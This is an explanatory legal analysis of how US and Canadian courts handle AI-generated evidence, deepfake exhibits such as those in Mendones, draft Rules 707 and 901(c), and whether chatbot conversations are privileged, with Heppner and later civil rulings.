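The committee held two hearings in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the lawyers who testified at the first were sceptical. Overley's *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* (2026) describes the opposition at the second as the most extensive so far, but much of it as constructive. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that met the February deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

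Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated" because it could include emails and faxes. Others thought the exemption for simple instruments was too vague. One witness had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). He also wanted Rule 707 to have criteria separate from Rule 702's. The committee rejected that idea because the same AI output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it.

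A more basic objection was that the rule might let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) approved of the committee's goals but argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable AI output. A party that now hires an expert might read Rule 707 as permission to do without one.

Some commenters therefore wanted to require an expert every time. Lawyers could then question the expert about the program's failures, since they cannot cross-examine the program itself. Others replied that good validation studies could prove reliability without an expert, and that a strict requirement might look outdated once the technology improved. A party with a sound independent study might also be unable to afford a witness to explain it.

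Furman's committee considered three new versions in May. In one, a party would always need an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. In another, the expert would also have to testify at trial, so Rule 707 would have added almost nothing to Rule 702. Members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

### The revised draft applied to Weber

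The revised Rule 707 covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence. It uses a federal statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. The rule does not apply to facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, a practice called judicial notice. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps.

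*Weber* was a state case with an expert, so Rule 707 would not have governed it. But suppose Owen Weber's lawyer had not called Ranson and had instead asked a paralegal to testify in federal court that Copilot valued the investment at $949,070.97. A human who gave that valuation would normally have to be an expert, so the revised rule would apply.

The figure would help the court if it were right. The lawyer would have to show that it rested on sufficient data, which he could not do without knowing which returns Copilot had used. He would also need evidence that the method was reliable, such as a study of how accurately Copilot calculates investment returns. Finally, he would have to show that Copilot had handled this investment properly, including fees and taxes, and explain why the calculation began more than three years before the trust owned the property.

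The paralegal could not explain any of this, and neither could Ranson, so calling him as a witness would not have been enough. Under the committee's draft commentary, judges should consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Schopf's three answers would count against the lawyer here, though a 0.3% spread might not matter if a study had shown that such answers were normally within 1% of the truth. The notice requirement would also have been a problem, because Ranson wrote his second report during the hearing.

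The commentary also recommends that judges usually exclude the output of systems whose results nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe how the developer trained the system and show that it makes few errors. It attributes the difficulty to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is misleading. A language model is hard to explain because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. Testing the system on cases with known answers is sensible either way.

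On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that the changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment, but decided not to begin one yet. Members voted unanimously to discuss the draft and a possible rule on deepfakes with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn.

### Whether the problem exists yet

The US Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that AI evidence without an expert was a problem people expected but had not yet seen in court. She also feared the rule would cover tools that prosecutors use every day, many of which combine AI with older software. The exception for judicial notice did not reassure her, because judges might disagree about which tools qualified. In her view, judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

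The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, arguing that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were seeing it too. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert. But she thought that if an AI tool then searched the messages for patterns and inferred who was working with whom, courts should test the result as they would test an analyst's opinion.

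Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the current rules a judge could admit such a conclusion through a witness with no expertise and never consider Rule 702, which she called untenable.

The lack of reported cases gives the Justice Department only limited support, because trial judges often rule on evidence aloud and publish nothing. A defence lawyer who does not realise that a chart of contacts came from AI will also not raise an objection for the judge to rule on. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and public defenders have to respond to it. But Rule 611 is a poor substitute for a reliability test, because it concerns the order and manner in which parties present evidence, and a judge could admit the chart without breaking it.

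### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. He thinks the existing rules can handle experts who use AI, but that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

If the officer testified that a neighbour had identified the defendant, the defence could object that this was hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement, though there are many exceptions for statements thought to be trustworthy. The rules define a statement as something that a "person" asserts, so ChatGPT's answer is not hearsay. Bellin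 would extend the definition to include statements by AI. The officer's testimony about ChatGPT's answer would then be inadmissible unless it fitted an exception.

Applying hearsay law to AI output would be simple to explain, and lawyers already know when to make a hearsay objection. Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker into court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. Bellin thinks the existing hearsay exceptions would still separate good AI evidence from bad "surprisingly well".

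Some of those exceptions would be awkward to apply to software. Courts admit statements made in sudden excitement, for example, on the theory that a startled person has no time to invent a lie, and software has no equivalent. The residual exception, Rule 807, is more promising. It lets a judge admit hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it to a facial recognition match, however, the judge would have to ask how the developer had tested the program and how often it was wrong. A judge would ask much the same questions under Rule 707, so Bellin's proposal may change how the objection begins more than how the judge decides it.

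### The proposals in late 2026

The committee scheduled its symposium with outside experts for October 2026. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which campaigns for business defendants, the purpose was to decide whether the draft rules were needed and how to word them. No formal decision from the meeting appears to have been reported by early December.

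Rule 707 looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract treats the rule as already abandoned, which goes further than the committee did in May. Furman told members that a rule published for comment in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. The committee did not publish the rule that summer, so even if it revives the rule, the earliest realistic date is now December 2029.

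Ontario may adopt rules on AI evidence before the United States does. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules for civil cases that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to release the text in November. Until the American rules change, a federal judge who is given an AI result without an expert can still exclude it as irrelevant or confusing, as McCullough did with the video in *Puloka*, but usually only if the other side notices and objects.

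## Faked recordings as evidence: Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

Unlike the witnesses in *Weber* and *Puloka*, who admitted using AI, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* offered AI-generated videos as genuine recordings of a witness. A California judge dismissed the case for this reason on 9 September 2025. It appears to be one of the first cases in which a court detected a deepfake offered as real evidence.

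Ariel and Maridol Mendones had no lawyer in their housing dispute. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment and attached videos, photographs and screenshots of messages. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses shown were dead or unreachable, which made the judge more suspicious. On 11 July Kolakowski ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits under oath.

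### What gave the videos away

Two of the videos supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas giving a statement. Haas also appeared in another exhibit that the judge accepted as real, so the judge could compare the videos with it. Michael Berman, a commentator who quotes the order at length, lists the differences the judge found in accent, rhythm, gestures and choice of words. The figure in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, and moved its mouth out of time with the words.

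Other exhibits had cruder flaws. A picture from a Ring doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said that one screenshot came from Instagram and another from a Zoom chat, but both had the same menu bar. Some of the metadata, the hidden information about when and how a device made a file, included a copyright claim that the judge suspected someone had added later.

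Maridol Mendones replied that the videos did involve AI but that Haas had supplied them. Kolakowski did not believe her, noting that one video's metadata listed the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus and that Apple's own AI features require a much newer phone. This reasoning is weak because anyone can generate a video with another company's software, and the judge already doubted the metadata. The comparison with the genuine video was much better evidence.

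### Why the judge ended the case

Kolakowski thought a fine would be too mild. The plaintiffs had gone further than citing invented cases, and checking evidence for deepfakes takes time that overworked courts do not have. She could have excluded the fake exhibits and let the case continue, but she called that "effectively toothless" because she or the defendants might miss other fakes.

The judge also decided against asking the district attorney to consider prosecution, which she described as "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". Dismissal ended the lawsuit in which the plaintiffs had tried to deceive the court, whereas a prosecution could have given them criminal records and left the lawsuit in place.

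The plaintiffs contested Kolakowski's tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on it, and she dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. The second dismissal in Jeffrey's headline, *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*, is probably a later refusal to reconsider. The main objection to *Flycatcher*, that a client lost through its lawyer's misconduct, does not apply here because Kolakowski found that the Mendoneses themselves had intentionally submitted false evidence.

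The judge still suspected other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal evidence committee, thought the video was among the least convincing deepfakes ever made. A court may have little chance of noticing a convincing one without help from the opposing party.

### The low bar for authentication

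Kolakowski had to decide whether the videos were fake because she was considering a punishment. At an ordinary jury trial in federal court, the judge decides under Rule 901 only whether a reasonable jury could find a recording genuine. The rule gives examples of sufficient proof, such as testimony from someone who knows the facts or evidence that a process produces accurate results. Some items, including newspapers, need no supporting witness under Rule 902.

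This low bar made sense when a convincing fake video required skill and money. But it makes a deepfake easy to authenticate, because a witness can honestly recognise a face or voice that software has copied.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia about a settlement, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake of his voice. The federal judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew how he spoke. In *United States v. Martinez*, a defendant in California claimed wiretap recordings were fraudulent or made by AI, and asked to inspect the equipment. The judge refused because the government could authenticate the recordings, but left him free to argue this to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules collected both cases while considering whether Rule 901 needs to change.

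### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901 but has not adopted it. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If that party does so, the side offering the item must show that it is "more likely than not authentic" before the judge may admit it.

An opponent therefore cannot force an inquiry just by calling a video a deepfake. But if the opponent has actual evidence of fakery, the proponent must convince the judge that the recording is authentic, and a witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily be enough. The opponent must normally give notice before trial. If the judge admits the recording, the opponent can still tell the jury that it is fake, just as a defendant can still tell a jury that the police forced him to confess.

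Suppose a shop owner sues a former employee for theft and offers a video that appears to show her emptying the till. A colleague testifies that he recognises her and the shop. She produces phone records that place her in another town on the evening of the alleged theft, and the shop's security system has no recording for that hour. After hearing all this, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the video is genuine.

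Under the present rule, the video can still go to the jury, because a reasonable juror could believe the colleague.

Under the draft, the phone records and the missing file would probably be enough to support a finding of fabrication. The shop owner would then have to persuade the judge that the video is more than 50% likely to be authentic. If the judge put the likelihood at 30%, the jury would not see the video. But if the employee had only called the video a deepfake and offered no evidence, the shop owner would not have to meet the higher standard, and the jury could see the video despite the judge's doubts.

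The higher standard would also exclude some genuine recordings. If the judge's estimates are accurate, 30 of every 100 videos rated 30% likely to be genuine are real, and the draft would keep them from the jury along with the 70 fakes. This may be acceptable, but only if judges can estimate the chance of a fake reasonably well.

The draft would matter most in jury trials. A judge sitting alone decides both whether to admit a video and whether to believe it, so a video she thinks is 30% likely to be genuine is unlikely to prove much even if she admits it. Several of the known disputes arose without a jury, including *Mendones* and *Burnley*. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, worries about restraining orders, which judges often grant quickly. He told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, create a threatening message and obtain an order against him. A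 stricter standard would help only if he could challenge the recording before the judge signed the order.

### How often judges see such challenges

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges for the committee, and 931 of them (45%) responded. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge across 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of about 24 to 28. Most of the judges who specified the type of case had seen these challenges only in civil cases.

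The survey measured accusations. The number of fakes could be higher or lower, because an accusation may be wrong and a good fake may go unchallenged. A judge who noticed a fake without prompting from the parties, as Kolakowski did, could truthfully have answered no. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes and restraining orders. Still, the results suggest that federal judges were not yet spending much time on deepfake claims.

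Of the judges with no experience of a challenge who answered the question, 55% wanted the rules amended, compared with five of the 15 judges with experience. The second group is too small to conclude much from, but its answers give the committee little reason to think that judges who have faced the problem found the present rules unworkable. Among the judges without experience, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger, so many would already apply something like the draft's first step.

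One judge's response led the researchers to a more serious case in Texas, *United States v. Hernandez*. An informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case against that person dismissed without explaining why on the public record. The fabrication became public in January 2026, when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material, and that nothing on the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it.

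Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because grand juries, which decide whether to bring serious federal charges, do not have to follow the rules on authentication. The case also never reached a trial, where the defence could have used the draft rule. The Texas case is better evidence that investigators need to check informants' recordings than that trial judges need a new rule.

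### Whether software or people can detect fakes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned American judges about deepfakes. OpenAI said that courts might have no reliable way to detect them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), dates the statement to 15 October and adds that, in OpenAI's view, even better technology may not provide a scientific method of detecting them. That weakens an argument for delay made in May by Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department, who urged the committee to see how the race between generators and detectors developed.

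The committee's papers describe a test of general chatbots that supports the warning. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, made 20 false videos with OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. ChatGPT failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 92.5% of the time, Grok 95% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks in place, the failure rates fell to 7.5%, 30% and zero, respectively. Newer models may do better, and the results may not apply to specialist detectors. But visible watermarks give little protection against people who are willing to fake evidence, because a free tool can remove them.

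Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead a court if fakes are rare. Suppose a tool flags 86% of fakes and 14% of genuine recordings. If it examines 1,000 recordings, 20 of them fake, it will flag about 17 fakes and 137 genuine recordings, so only about one in nine flagged recordings will be fake. A judge who hears that the tool is "86% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged recording has an 86% chance of being fake.

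People may be no better at detecting fakes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier showed 28 images, videos, audio clips and pieces of text to 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, and asked which were authentic and which came from AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They were at chance for images and audio, and below it for video and text.

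Participants too often accepted fake images and audio as genuine and rejected genuine videos and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately.

These results undermine one of Capra's arguments for the draft. He expects judges to become better than jurors at recognising deepfakes because they will see more of them. The study gives no sign that legal training helps people tell fakes from genuine items by looking, though it did not test judges with years of experience in such disputes. The worse-than-chance result may also depend on which 28 items the researchers chose, since a few very convincing fakes or odd-looking genuine clips could lower everyone's score.

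In court, however, a judge can use much more than the recording itself. Kolakowski had a genuine video for comparison, the file's metadata and the plaintiffs' sworn answers. Wang and his colleagues want judges to routinely use such information, along with technical screening and expert help, and to treat no single tool as decisive. They would keep the draft's higher standard for the proponent, but the opponent would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion, which appears easier to meet than the draft's first step.

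The most useful evidence may be on the device that supposedly made the recording. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article the committee reprinted, checks a photograph's place among the others on the phone, the record of its creation, and any matching messages or backups. If a screenshot shows a threatening text but the phone's message database has no such text, the screenshot is probably fake. The method can fail if someone photographs an AI image on a screen, because the phone will record the result as a genuine new photograph.

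Some cameras and editing programs now attach a cryptographic record of a file's origin and edits. These records could settle many disputes cheaply once they are common, but most photographs offered in court still lack them. Judges should not treat a missing record as a sign of forgery, because they would then reject ordinary evidence from older phones.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give to someone caught on a genuine recording. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, real evidence becomes easier to deny. Participants in Wang's study tended to reject genuine videos, which suggests that such denials could work on jurors.

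Canadian judges have guidance on both risks. The lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidance creates no new law and does not bind courts. It applies existing tools, including cross-examination and proof of who has handled a file. Judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or dismissing it without consideration.

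The guidance refers to two 2025 decisions from the Ontario Court of Justice, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but nothing supported the claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage, so the court rejected it. An Iowa appeals court similarly upheld the use of a video in *State v. Amyda*, a 2026 sexual abuse case, because the defendant had pointed to no evidence that it was a deepfake. The defendant had still been able to tell the jury, without support, that the video was fake.

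New York's highest court was much more receptive to doubts about video evidence in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case it decided in February 2026. The videos appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The videos showed furniture that really was in the room, but the majority thought this proved little because deepfakes often build on pictures of real places. The majority also noted that someone who had possession of the videos was skilled with technology.

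The majority was right that a familiar room does not prove that the events in a video happened. However, technical skill shows only that a person might be able to make a fake, and many people now can. Judge Madeline Singas, dissenting, warned that a party could claim a video was a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert. She quoted draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. Under its first step, the party challenging the videos would have needed evidence that someone had fabricated them.

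Even an unsupported claim of fabrication can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing over a confrontation with casino security said that someone had altered the footage to include words he never spoke. He relied on a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police supplied a sworn statement, the casino's owner supplied an expert report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. A judge applying the draft could have asked first whether the jolt was enough to support a finding of fabrication.

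The draft does not directly stop lawyers from telling jurors that they can no longer trust any video. According to its commentary, judges can already limit such arguments. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case.

### Whether to adopt the rule now

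The committee agrees on most of the draft but disagrees on whether courts need it. Furman reported in May 2026 that the committee would keep working on the draft without proposing it for adoption, so that a rule would be ready if deepfakes became common. Members who wanted to wait argued that judges had long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and that the risk of prosecution already deters people from offering fakes.

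Capra responds that careful judges cannot fix the standard of proof by themselves. Under the present rule, a judge can demand evidence from the opponent, as the Iowa case shows. But even if the opponent produces strong evidence of fabrication, the proponent still needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine. This is the main reason to change Rule 901, and it holds even though few challenges have been reported.

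The draft's first step may be both too hard and too easy to meet. Shapiro asked how anyone could show fabrication if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at where a file came from and what surrounds it on the device, but an opponent may have no access to the device. Furman had the opposite concern, that a criminal defendant might meet the requirement simply by swearing that he is not the person in the video. If judges accepted that, prosecutors would often have to prove that their recordings were genuine, and defendants could exploit the liar's dividend through a sworn denial. The commentary should say whether a bare denial is enough.

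The draft also covers only fabrications by generative AI. That limit would have caused trouble in *Mendones*, where someone could have used ordinary photo-editing software to paste the man into the doorbell picture. An opponent might prove an image false and then have to argue about which program made it. Capra defends the limit, arguing that other fakes are easier to detect and that a wider rule would disturb settled law on social media evidence. But a judge with good reason to think a recording is false has the same reason for caution whatever software produced it.

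The law professor Ed Cheng thinks no special rule is necessary. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the person who presents them, much as they do with spoken testimony. Capra replies that many jurors could be fooled before their expectations adjust. General distrust also would not help them tell a genuine video from a fake, and it would hurt the party whose video is genuine.

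Waiting has a drawback because the deepfake draft would still have to go through the same slow process as Rule 707. Holding a finished text in reserve saves only drafting time. It would have been reasonable to publish the draft in summer 2026, gather examples from trial lawyers and withdraw it if few emerged. It is unclear whether the project that Law360 described as close to being shelved includes the deepfake draft.

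States can act without waiting for the federal committee. Officials in New York, California and Texas have been working on policies for deepfake evidence, and Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer who asked to see the original phone might catch a client's fake before it reached the court, but the Louisiana duty would not have applied to the Mendoneses, who represented themselves. For cases like theirs, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published a short list of questions judges can ask about a recording: where it came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it, and what other evidence supports it.

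## Privacy of chatbot conversations: United States v. Heppner

In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner's lawyers argued that prosecutors had no right to read his conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Nobody disputed that the conversations were genuine. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected the lawyers' argument on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier American ruling on whether privilege or the work-product doctrine protects what a suspect types into a public chatbot.

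Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 of these documents. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until Rakoff had ruled.

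Heppner's lawyers said he had typed information he learned from them into Claude, created the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They admitted they had not told him to use Claude.

### Attorney-client privilege

The privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, is intended to be confidential and kept so, and is made to obtain or give legal advice. Judges apply the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three.

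Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the privilege claim. A discussion of a lawsuit between two friends without law licences isn't privileged either. Rakoff quoted Ira Robbins's article *Against an AI Privilege*, which argues that privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

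This reasoning does not fully answer Heppner's argument. A client who writes notes for a meeting with her lawyer can often claim privilege for them, even though a notepad is not a lawyer. Heppner said he had used Claude for much the same purpose, so the judge had to decide whether using Claude was more like writing on a notepad or more like sharing the information with a friend.

Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected his conversations with Claude to be confidential. He wrote that Heppner had shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party before his lawyers saw them. Under the privacy policy that Rakoff cited, Anthropic collected what users typed and what Claude generated, used both for training, and could pass data to others, including government regulators. It could also disclose personal data in connection with a lawsuit without waiting for a subpoena.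 Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege for that advice too.

Rakoff found the third element, the purpose of the conversations, a closer question. Because no lawyer had asked Heppner to use Claude, Rakoff considered whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself and disregarded his plan to consult his lawyers later. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it generated a reply stating that it was not a lawyer and that users should consult one. That reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because he did not type the question and people can seek legal advice from a source that disclaims giving it.

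Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he sent them to his lawyers, because sending a lawyer a document that was not already privileged does not make it privileged.

### Work product

Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because of a current or expected lawsuit or prosecution. It is harder to lose than privilege, since showing the material to an outsider does not necessarily end it. But it is weaker than privilege in that an opponent can sometimes obtain the material by proving a substantial need for it.

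Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had expected a prosecution when he wrote the documents, but the claim failed because Heppner had prepared them "on his own volition". Under Second Circuit decisions, the material must come from a lawyer or someone working at a lawyer's request, because the protection is meant to let lawyers plan a case in private. A client's papers may also qualify if they would reveal the lawyer's thinking, but Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy, although they had influenced it.

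Heppner also relied on a rule of criminal procedure that exempts documents a defendant makes while defending a case. Rakoff replied that the rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, so it did not protect these documents, which the FBI had seized under a warrant that Heppner did not challenge.

### The Michigan ruling on ChatGPT

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Anthony Patti (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Detroit, refused to make a litigant reveal how she had used ChatGPT. In that case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and related companies for employment discrimination. She was representing herself after her lawyers had withdrawn. The companies demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

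Patti refused because the companies had asked 18 days after discovery closed and the information had little or no relevance. Patti added that even if it had been relevant, the federal civil rule on work product, Rule 26(b)(3), protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, and a self-represented litigant can rely on it.

The companies replied that Warner had waived the protection by giving her material to ChatGPT. Patti held that a litigant waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". But he had already rejected the request as late and irrelevant, so his decision did not depend on the work-product reasoning, and other judges may give that reasoning less weight.

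### Whether the two rulings conflict

The two results are compatible. Warner brought a civil case without a lawyer, while Heppner faced criminal charges and had a team of lawyers. Patti also did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out. He cited decisions under which disclosure to an outsider ends privilege but not work-product protection, so he might have agreed with Rakoff about privilege.

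Rakoff held that Heppner's documents had never qualified for work-product protection, so he had no reason to consider waiver. Some accounts exaggerate the disagreement over work product. For example, Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) incorrectly states that he held that sharing material with an AI tool waives the protection.

Judges Rakoff and Patti disagree about whether a lawyer must be involved. Rakoff rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil ruling from his own court that protected a litigant's material even if no lawyer had directed the work. *Shih* applied the same civil rule as Patti. Patti might therefore protect the chats of a plaintiff who has a lawyer but uses ChatGPT on her own initiative, while Rakoff might not.

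*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff by arguing that Second Circuit precedent bound him. This is a good defence of the result in *Heppner*, because the main precedents came from grand jury investigations, but a weaker defence of his criticism of *Shih*, because the civil rule expressly covers material prepared by a party.

### Later rulings and a possible appeal

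Three more trial-level judges protected AI conversations in civil cases between March and June 2026. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that Archie Morgan, a self-represented plaintiff in Colorado, could claim work-product protection for his use of AI. She noted that Google has access to millions of people's emails, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all privacy. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, because their design encourages people to confide in them. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers. A self-represented litigant is his own advocate, so there is no such separation.

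Morgan still had to name his AI tool because he appeared to have given it documents that V2X had marked confidential, and he could not explain how naming it would reveal his strategy. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting such documents into the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and similar products.

On 3 June Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court extended work-product protection to a party that had lawyers in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Texas's work-product rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". Dorfman read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately, ordered Tate to hand over some pages that were not work product, and protected the rest. Tate also had to disclose any discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT.

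The next day, in *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) of a New York trial court quashed a subpoena that sought a user's conversations from OpenAI instead of from the user. The user, John Recchio, was a self-represented defendant in a business dispute who had used ChatGPT to prepare his filings. Fischer adopted the reasoning in *Morgan*. Her own analysis is thin, because she noted that New York protects material prepared "solely" for litigation but did not examine whether all of Recchio's conversations met that test. She also warned him that his use of AI was hindering the lawsuit and that he must follow the state's new AI rule.

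*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and says that all four civil decisions distinguish it because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers. But Patti's order never mentions *Heppner*, and Dorfman openly disagreed with it in a case where the party had lawyers. *Are AI prompts privileged?* (New England Biz Law Update, 2026) predicts that courts will eventually treat AI research like any other preparation for a lawsuit. The civil rulings support that prediction on work product but barely address privilege.

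No appeals court appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025, updated in 2026). In October he changed lawyers and Rakoff postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, as Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. Heppner reportedly plans to appeal. The appeal judges could think Rakoff was wrong about the documents and still uphold the conviction, if they find that the mistake did not affect the verdict.

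### What could change the result

If Heppner's lawyers had asked him to use Claude, he would have had a much better claim. Rakoff wrote that Claude "might arguably" have then acted like a skilled professional working as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision under which the privilege can cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs. A lawyer's request would also meet the Second Circuit's condition for work product. But it would not change Anthropic's privacy policy, so a judge could still find that the conversations were not confidential.

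The business versions of ChatGPT and Claude exclude customers' data from training by default and come with contractual promises of confidentiality, according to National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged*. Individual users can opt out of training, but the provider can still disclose their data to the authorities. A business contract alone would not have been enough to establish Heppner's privilege claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era*, an employee who consults a chatbot on her own initiative is still not talking to a lawyer, and a judge may find that she was not seeking legal advice.

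Under Rakoff's reasoning, the safest arrangement is therefore to use a business account on a lawyer's written instruction, though he did not decide whether that would be enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including whether the protections cover a lawyer's own use of AI. Lawyers who use these tools must also meet their professional duty of confidentiality.

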